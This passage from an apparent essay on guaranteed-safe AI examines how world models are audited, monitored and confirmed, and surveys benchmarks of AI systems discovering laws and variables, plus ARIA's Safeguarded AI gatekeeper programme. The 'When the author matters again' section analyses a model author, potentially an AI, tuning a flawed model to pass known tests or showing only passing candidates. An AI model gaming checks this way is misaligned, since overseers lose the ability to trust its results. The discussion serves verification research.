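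Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because people can reasonably describe the same situation in different ways. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had language models write 135 models of simple games. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical audit but only 28 exactly matched a reference written by people, though some of the others may have differed only in their level of detail.

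An expert audit (Level 3) depends on how well people can read formal descriptions. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formal rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer yes, no because some permitted plan would lose, or no because no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. They did well on rules that guaranteed a win but were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the team to lose. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference.

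Most of these participants were not experts, and they had only a short introduction to the notation. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions in ordinary language and found 21 of the 22 errors that the team confirmed. An attempt to prove a theorem exposed the other error, but nobody knows how many errors both methods missed.

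That reviewer could compare each formal problem with a written description, but someone auditing the tank equation has to compare it with the tank itself. A missing term is harder to notice than a wrong one. An expert reading the equation will check that 0.1 is the right filling rate, but she will notice that rain is missing only if she thinks of it herself.

### Independent modellers

Several modellers are more likely to think of rain than a single modeller is. If three modellers each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking it, independently of one another, the chance that all three overlook it is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning to redundant components, provided that the components fail independently.

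The condition is hard to meet. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all three modellers work from records of the same dry summer and therefore miss rain together. Each can still have a 10 per cent chance of missing it overall, but the chance that all three miss it is about 5 per cent, fifty times the 0.1 per cent it would be if their errors were independent.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson had people at two universities write 27 versions from one specification, then ran a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same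 test substantially more often than independence would predict. *Probably not*, a page of University of Washington course notes, concludes that extra versions may give an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

The idea has become popular again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains. But different language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three well-known models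 had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Asking one model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. If someone averages $N$ answers from the same model, the expected squared error is

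$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $A$ measures errors that all its answers to a given question share, and $B$ measures how much those answers vary. Averaging reduces only the last term. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7 per cent, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent. Letting the models debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. Agreement after a debate is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

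These models were fairly small, and the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. But Kim and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect that better models will make more independent mistakes. Independent modelling is still worthwhile, because one modeller may notice what another has missed, and a disagreement shows that at least one model needs rechecking. But it doesn't justify multiplying small probabilities together unless someone has also shown that the modellers don't miss the same things.

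### Monitoring during use

A monitor tests the model under the conditions the AI creates. If the engineers wrongly chose model A and let a controller set the pressure, a monitor would soon record levels that are very unlikely under model A.

How soon a test can refute a world model depends on what the model predicts. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends models that can be accurate without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A single reliable reading of 51 degrees refutes such a model. Refuting a claim about frequencies takes much longer. If the model gives rain a 1 per cent chance in any hour and the true figure is 2 per cent, the monitor needs more than a thousand hours of records to tell the two apart with much confidence.

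The safety proof shows that the system is safe if the world model is right, and monitoring is used to look for evidence that the model is wrong. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", but this would be right only if the guarantee were unconditional.

A monitor can only use what its sensors measure, though, and there may be no sign that the model is wrong about a rare disaster until it happens.

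### Models nobody has proposed

Suppose the engineers set the pressure to 2 several times and the level stays around its average. They reject model A and accept model B. But the result also fits a third model, in which people use less water on cold days, and this raises both the pressure and the level. To distinguish this model from B, the engineers would have to set the level and watch the pressure, and they may see no reason to do so if nobody has thought of the weather.

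The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often list the candidate theories, refute all but one and accept the one that remains. Stanford considers this reliable only if the list included all the plausible candidates, as Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin, who thought parents' features directly cause the similar features of their offspring. He didn't consider that both might have a common cause, which we now know to be genetic material.

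The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this worry before Stanford did. Discussing experiments that were supposed to decide whether light consists of projectiles or waves, he asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Stanford adds a historical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, but nobody had thought of them yet. Stanford argues that this happened repeatedly in almost every field, so our best current theories probably have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of.

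Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Philip Kitcher wants to see a rival theory before he gives up a good one. He was replying to a related argument, and Stanford agrees that a bare possibility is no reason for doubt. But Stanford offers the historical record as evidence that there really are such rivals.
- Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith point out that Stanford's detailed cases concern individual scientists. A large scientific community with more time may find what Darwin missed. Stanford answers that the range of serious alternatives seems to have no clear limit.
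- Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's sample is biased, because he studied theories that scientists later replaced. Naturally, a better alternative existed in each of those cases. They don't show how often a theory has no serious rival left to find.
- Other defenders of science argue that later theories keep important parts of earlier ones. Stanford replies that this is little help unless we can tell in advance which parts will survive.

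Ruhmkorff seems right that Stanford hasn't shown that every theory has an unconceived rival, but a particular world model might still have one. Kitcher's reply is reasonable for someone deciding which theory to believe, but less reasonable for someone who has to guarantee that a rare disaster won't happen, because the disaster could still happen if a rival that nobody has proposed is true.

The last reply is stronger for engineering than for theories of nature. Newton's mechanics is false, but engineers can still use it to build safe bridges. An unconceived model of the tank matters only if it allows the water to pass 5 metres in a case where the equation doesn't. Stanford also aims his argument at subjects where we have reason to doubt that we can list all the plausible theories, so it has less force for a covered tank than for the world economy.

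### Corroboration and confirmation

Popper called a theory corroborated if it had survived severe tests, meaning tests that it would probably have failed if it were false. He regarded corroboration as a report on past performance, from which nothing follows about future performance. He still thought it reasonable to act on the best-tested theory, since there is nothing better to act on. That advice helps engineers choose between two equations, but it can't give them the error rate that a quantitative guarantee needs. Popper would also have rejected the rule of three as a forecast, because it assumes that $p$ will stay the same.

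Bayesian confirmation assigns each hypothesis a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. The updated probabilities can be used to calculate how likely each outcome of the next trial is, but the answer depends on the starting probabilities.

Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most one in a million, and think that otherwise it is one in 10,000. After 30,000 trials without a failure, they can be over 99 per cent sure that it is at most one in a million. The rule of three would require a hundred times as many trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly suggests that high prior confidence could make the amount of testing needed for self-driving cars feasible. But the engineers' result depends on their assumption that the failure rate isn't, for example, one in 100,000. If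 it were, they would still have had a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

The engineers also need a starting probability for models that nobody has proposed. Suppose they give models A and B 40 per cent each and reserve 20 per cent for unknown models. If the pump experiment rules out A, and the unknown models predicted the result as well as B did, B rises to 67 per cent and the unknown models to 33 per cent. So ruling out one known model also makes the unknown ones more probable. The engineers could hide this by giving the unknown models zero probability at the start, but then no evidence could ever raise it.

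### When the author matters again

Who wrote a model makes no difference to whether the model is adequate, but it can affect how much a successful test shows. Suppose a fraction $f$ of an author's models are flawed, flawed models pass the tests with probability $b$, and sound ones always pass. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{fb}{fb + (1-f)}.$$

Suppose 20 per cent of models are flawed, sound models always pass the tests, and flawed ones pass with probability 0.1. A model that passes is then flawed with probability $0.02/0.82$, or about 2.4 per cent. But if the model's author knows the tests and can adjust a flawed model until it fits them, so that it passes with probability 0.9, the probability that a passing model is flawed rises to $0.18/0.98$, or about 18 per cent. This is close to the original 20 per cent, so the engineers learn almost nothing from the same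 result on the same tests.

A passing result can mislead even if no one is dishonest. If an AI system generates 20 flawed models, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Someone who sees only a model that passed may think it has survived a severe test, when the search was very likely to produce a pass. To interpret the result, the engineers need to know how many candidates the system tried.

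The table gives the probability that a model is flawed even though it has passed, for authors with different records:

| Share of the author's models that are flawed | Flawed models never pass | Pass with probability 0.1 | Pass with probability 0.9 | Always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0% | 2.4% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 9.1% | 47% | 50% |

If a check never passes a flawed candidate, the author's record makes no difference to how far a passing candidate can be trusted. A sound proof checker comes very close to this standard. Tests of a world model can't meet it, so where a model came from remains evidence about its quality.

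Good testing can still make the model's origin matter less. If the engineers choose new experiments after the author has handed over the model, the author can't fit the model to the results. The probability that a flawed model passes may then fall back towards 0.1, and repeated experiments of different kinds can lower it further. But if all the experiments take place in dry weather, for example, none can reveal that the model lacks a term for rain. A flaw that no experiment can reveal belongs in the table's last column, and the engineers then have only the author's record as evidence.

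## Experiments on AI systems that build models

Most of the evidence on how well AI systems build world models comes from experiments in which researchers asked a system to build a model and compared the result with an answer they already knew. Scores range from about 90 per cent to zero, and much of the difference depends on how much of the model people had supplied in advance. In every experiment, someone had to choose the variables, set the range of models the AI could propose, and decide how to score them.

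### World models written as programs

WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024) is an early system in which a language model writes a world model as a program. An agent moves around a simple puzzle and records what each move does. The language model then writes Python code that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. If the code mispredicts a recorded move, the language model receives the error and revises the code. The code must also imply that the agent can reach a reward, which leads the agent to explore before it has found one. WorldCoder needed fewer moves than conventional reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

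People can audit such a program, but the puzzles came with a list of objects and their positions, so the language model only had to find the rules that connected them. Simon's program BACON had the same advantage.

Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to help build explicit mechanistic models, and scores them on how well they forecast results under experimental conditions the agent has not tried. This is a harder and better test than agreement with past records, because two models can fit the same records and still predict different results for an intervention.

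Language models can be good at finding scientific laws when people name the relevant quantities. In a chemistry benchmark from Kabra and colleagues' *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), an agent must find the law for the starting speed of an enzyme reaction. It is given the variables that determine the speed, which are five concentrations, the temperature and the acidity, and it chooses which combinations to try. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, used an ordinary agent loop and found the exact law 87.7 per cent of the time.

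AI systems have also improved on formulas that people already used. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an agent that looks for scaling laws, formulas that predict how an AI model's performance changes with quantities such as its size. The agent's formulas extrapolated more accurately than the established human ones on every task. This is a useful result on real data, but the agent was still looking for a relationship between variables that people had measured.

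### Recovering altered laws

Programs that search for physical laws usually start from a table of data. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) discusses AI Feynman, a 2020 program that can recover Newton's law of gravitation from a table with columns for the two masses, their positions and the gravitational constant. Newton had no such table and had to suppose that only these quantities mattered.

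LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark for language models, also uses fixed tables. Of its 239 problems, 111 rewrite known laws and 128 use artificial ones. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, object that a model may remember a known law even when it is rewritten, and that the artificial laws have little to do with real science.

Their own benchmark instead alters real laws, for example by making a force depend on the cube of a distance rather than its square. It includes 108 altered laws from 12 areas of physics. Each law appears in three tasks, once alone, once in a simple system and once in a complex one, for a total of 324. The AI chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, sees the output, and then submits the law as a Python function. In the larger systems, it may see only the motion a force produces and must work out the force using other equations the researchers supply.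 An answer counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, even if the constants are wrong.

In October 2025 GPT-5 scored highest, at 72.9 per cent, of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested. It found 92.4 per cent of the easiest laws when they appeared alone, but 29.9 per cent of the hardest laws in complex systems. When Zheng and colleagues added small measurement errors to the data (noise at a level of 0.0001), the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, fell by 13 to 15 per cent.

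Giving the models a tool for running code helped the weak ones but slightly hurt the strong ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the strong models used the tool to refine an early formula instead of continuing to look for a better one, but they consider their evidence only suggestive.

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues came close to GPT-5's score with a small model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which found 66.5 per cent of the laws with an ordinary agent loop and 72.1 per cent with their method, EpiCompass. They did not test the largest current models, which may well do better.

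EpiCompass makes an agent keep track of its hypotheses:

1. The agent proposes four candidate hypotheses and picks the most promising one.
2. It marks every experiment so far as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it, or neutral.
3. It updates its confidence in all the hypotheses and notes what none of them explains.
4. Before it submits an answer, it reviews the whole record and may run more experiments.

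With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the method reduced how often the agent kept believing a hypothesis despite evidence it had recognised as conflicting, from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent of runs. The share of runs in which the agent considered too narrow a range of hypotheses fell less, from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent. Careful record-keeping seems to help an agent more with judging the hypotheses it has than with finding new ones.

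Still, the agent in NewtonBench never has to work out whether the list of inputs is missing a quantity. *LLM-AutoSciLab* describes it as a setting in which the relevant variables "are already known". A high score is therefore good evidence that an AI can work out how the valve opening affects the water level, but weaker evidence that it would think to include rain as an input.

### Prediction without the right mechanism

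Astronomers can use Kepler's ellipse to predict where Mars will be without knowing about forces. That is enough for a calendar, but predicting where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine requires knowing about forces too. Similarly, a neural network that predicts orbits might have learned their shapes without learning what produces them.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets, and used a separate program to find a formula that matched its answers. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the formula should have been

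$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The resulting formula was much stranger, and it changed when a different sample of solar systems was used. The network seemed to rely on different rules of thumb for different sets of data.

In this experiment, people chose the planets' positions as the input, training shaped the network's internal model, and Newton's law was the standard for judging that model. The network may contain something equivalent to Newton's law that the further training failed to draw on. But someone who wants to use the network for a new purpose has the same difficulty drawing on it, so the network's accurate predictions of orbits don't justify relying on it for forces.

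In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in language models that state their theories openly. They built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that change over time, extra dimensions and invisible particles. The AI places test particles in a world, chooses when to measure their positions, and receives slightly noisy readings. After several rounds it submits a Python program and an explanation in words. The AI passes if the program predicts new paths with a normalised error below 10 per cent and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 against an expert's list of what matters in that world. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation.

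This leaves more to the AI than NewtonBench does, because nobody tells it whether there are hidden particles. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 22 and 36 per cent. Both models usually failed in worlds that depended on hidden structure. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one case, an agent measured at too few different times to notice that the force was changing.

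They also conclude that one system can predict better than another but explain worse, because GPT-5.5 predicted best and Opus 4.7 explained best. Their average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are too close to show much. The effect of extra experiments is more informative, because after the fourth round GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not, while Opus 4.7 improved at both. Yu and colleagues' results on the same benchmark also support this conclusion. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass cut the average prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

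Even a correct answer may not come from good reasoning. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of how AI agents reasoned in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of cases and revised a belief because something had refuted it in only 26 per cent, even when they reached the right answer. A good result in one of these tests is therefore weaker evidence about the next model the agent builds than it would be if the agent had used a reliable method.

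### When the variables are missing

In the most demanding of these experiments, the AI has to work out what there is to describe. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first teaches an agent a theory about a small world with 36 visible objects, in which each object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. The theory is exactly right for the training examples but wrong in general. Several objects can belong to one hidden individual, which acts through them in turn, so each object is active only some of the time. At regular intervals, maintenance groups the 36 objects into nine individuals, and most of the objects become inactive.

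The agent sees instrument readings from five parts of this world, with no reference to hidden individuals. It has 200 actions for moving, waiting, measuring or intervening. At the end, it has to predict three readings after an intervention it has never seen. A script written with knowledge of where to look can collect the data it needs and make the prediction in 39 actions.

Li and colleagues ran eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, through twelve versions of the world under four conditions. When the models had to find the right description themselves, they gave up the taught theory in 46 per cent of runs on average. None proposed the hidden property that groups the objects or restated the problem in terms of the individuals. The models often detected that the old theory had failed but couldn't replace it, much as engineers might see that the tank equation had failed without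 thinking of the buckling walls.

Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, ran inside their makers' own software on four versions of the world. They established about seven of the eighteen findings the world allows, twice the average for the eleven models. Fable 5.1 restated the problem in terms of individuals without help in five of its eight runs, but neither system proposed the hidden property in those runs. In one of them, Fable 5.1 predicted two readings exactly and missed the third by one.

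No system got all three readings right within 200 actions. With 600 actions, Fable 5.1 did so once, after Li and colleagues had given it a general description of the hidden law and gathered the relevant records in one place. Extra actions alone didn't always help. In one version, GPT-5.6 Sol had 2,000 actions, but by action 168 it had collected all the new evidence it would gather before the final prediction task, and it mostly waited after that.

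Some failures came from missing evidence rather than a lack of ideas, as agents rarely collected everything they needed to justify a new description. But in a separate check, Li and colleagues gave a model the complete evidence in a single prompt, and it still failed to make an exact prediction.

They also tried giving the agents more structure. Given a general description of the hidden law, the agents intervened about three times as often but established only about one more finding. Another method had agents keep rival theories and look for tests that could refute them. Runs without any intervention dropped from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the number of findings hardly changed. Agents can evidently learn to test more without getting much better at working out what the tests mean.

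Li and colleagues designed this world to be difficult and have not yet tested people in it, so people might fail too. The result still matters for guaranteed-safe AI, because a world model needs the right variables whether or not people could have found them.

The table shows how much of the work each experiment left to the AI:

| Experiment | Variables | Range of possible models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
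| WorldCoder | People supplied objects and positions | Python programs | Agreement with recorded moves, and a reachable reward |
| NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues) | People named the inputs | Formulas; every true law was an altered textbook law | The right mathematical form |
| Vafa and colleagues | People supplied planets' positions | Whatever the network could learn | Agreement with Newton's law of force |
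| DiscoverPhysics (Wiemann and colleagues) | People supplied positions, velocities and charges; the AI had to infer anything hidden | Python programs with up to five fitted constants | Prediction error and an expert's list |
| ULTRADISCOVERY, without help (Li and colleagues) | The AI had to construct them from instrument readings | Left to the AI | Findings in its notes, and three exact readings |

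In every case, people wrote the scoring rule, which they could do because they knew the answer. Nobody knows the right variables for a model of the world economy. In practice, people would have to judge from an AI's predictions whether it had found them, and Vafa and Wiemann's experiments show how a model can predict well without the right variables.

### Choosing experiments

AI systems have made faster progress at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this with eight new tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The system being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the researcher decides what to try next. Every researcher works with the same coding agent, so programming skill makes little difference. Each run may use up to 40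 hours on one powerful chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task under the same conditions, and took the best attempt as the standard. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reached in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. The average across tasks is geometric, so multipliers of 4 and 1 average to 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37 because results differed greatly between tasks. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

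The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has grown more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching a good result sooner.

Choosing experiments well would help an AI build world models. For example, the AI could choose to set the pressure in the water main itself instead of collecting another year of records. Wiemann and colleagues' results also suggest that good experiments lead to better explanations, since Opus 4.7 did better when it chose its own experiments than when a program chose them at random.

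In TasteVal, people chose the problem, supplied the data and wrote the scoring rule. Jaffe and Sherburn note that they did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. To see how much the results depended on the scoring rule, they hid it in four of the tasks and gave the models only a vaguer description. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see the rule. Even so, the drop suggests that a clear scoring rule accounts for part of the models' success.

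Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the AI systems' submissions by novelty. Many combined published methods and some modified one, but none contained a component missing from the literature. The models found none among about 1,600 further experiments. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive. The tasks may reward good use of known methods, so they provide little evidence on whether an AI could introduce a variable that nobody had thought of.

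The AI models were weak at telling real improvements from chance, which also matters for testing world models. The best human researchers measured early on how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

Choosing what to work on also belongs to the stage Laudan called pursuit. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, think AI may affect this stage most. They quote Peirce's view that testing hypotheses takes so many resources that economy should largely decide which ones to test. If AI makes some projects much easier, scientists may drift towards them without deciding that they are important. Someone building a world model could similarly run a thousand easy simulations to refine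 the filling rate and never have the walls inspected.

### Results that people can check but not understand

In some fields, AI systems already produce designs that experts can confirm but not explain. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe how Mario Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such detectors for decades. The AI produced more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive. The physicists could calculate how the designs would perform, using tools that did not depend on the AI, but after half a year they still couldn't see why the designs worked.

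This is a good example of the split between generation and verification. Opacity did little harm because the physicists could check the designs against a trusted model of light and mirrors. If an AI produced the world model itself, there might be no trusted model to check it against. Experts would then have to judge whether it left anything out, which is hard if they don't understand it.

Krenn and Champion suggest building "teacher" AIs that explain new ideas at a level people can follow, set exercises and answer questions. They also give an example of making results easier to understand by changing how a program represents them. Krenn's group once needed weeks to understand the quantum experiments that its software designed. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, which draws the experiments as simplified graphs, and the researchers could then often see at once why a design worked and apply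 the idea elsewhere. A similar approach might make machine-made world models easier to audit, but a clear explanation can just as easily omit a relevant factor, such as rain.

Krenn and Champion also warn that artificial scientists could have systematic blind spots, meaning possibilities they never explore because of some hidden bias in how people built them.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

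The best-known attempt to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA originally wanted to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

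The work had three parts. The first was a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates. The second was machine learning, including the use of advanced AI to help experts build mathematical models of complicated real systems. The third was applying the results in practice. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' intended output as a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages, which other parts of the programme would then use to write the world models. The theory teams' task was therefore to settle how people could express a world model and its uncertainty, not to model any particular system.

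Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the second phase of the machine-learning work, and it explained why in November (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leaders thought they would probably not have picked anyone. Based on the trend across the last four or five leading models, they had also come to expect that ordinary progress in AI would soon provide many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop.

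The trend they cited concerned software research and development, so it was reasonable to expect better code and proofs from it, and progress since then has supported that expectation. The trend is weaker evidence that AI will learn to find missing variables, which even Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra mostly failed to do in Li and colleagues' experiment. The original plan depended less on that ability, because experts were to build the models with help from AI and could have supplied the variables themselves.

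The programme's aims have changed since then. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised version of its thesis, that the 2024 version set out to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. She presents the new version as an evolution of that thinking. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove things about software and hardware in everyday use. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also seeking teams with experience in security, systems engineering and formal methods through a further call for proposals.

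These projects also need world models, but mostly of computers, and Barwise worried much less about those than about models of a computer's surroundings. The new direction makes useful guarantees more likely soon, but it postpones the harder task of modelling systems that people did not design, such as an economy or an ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues expected to need machine-made world models most for those systems.
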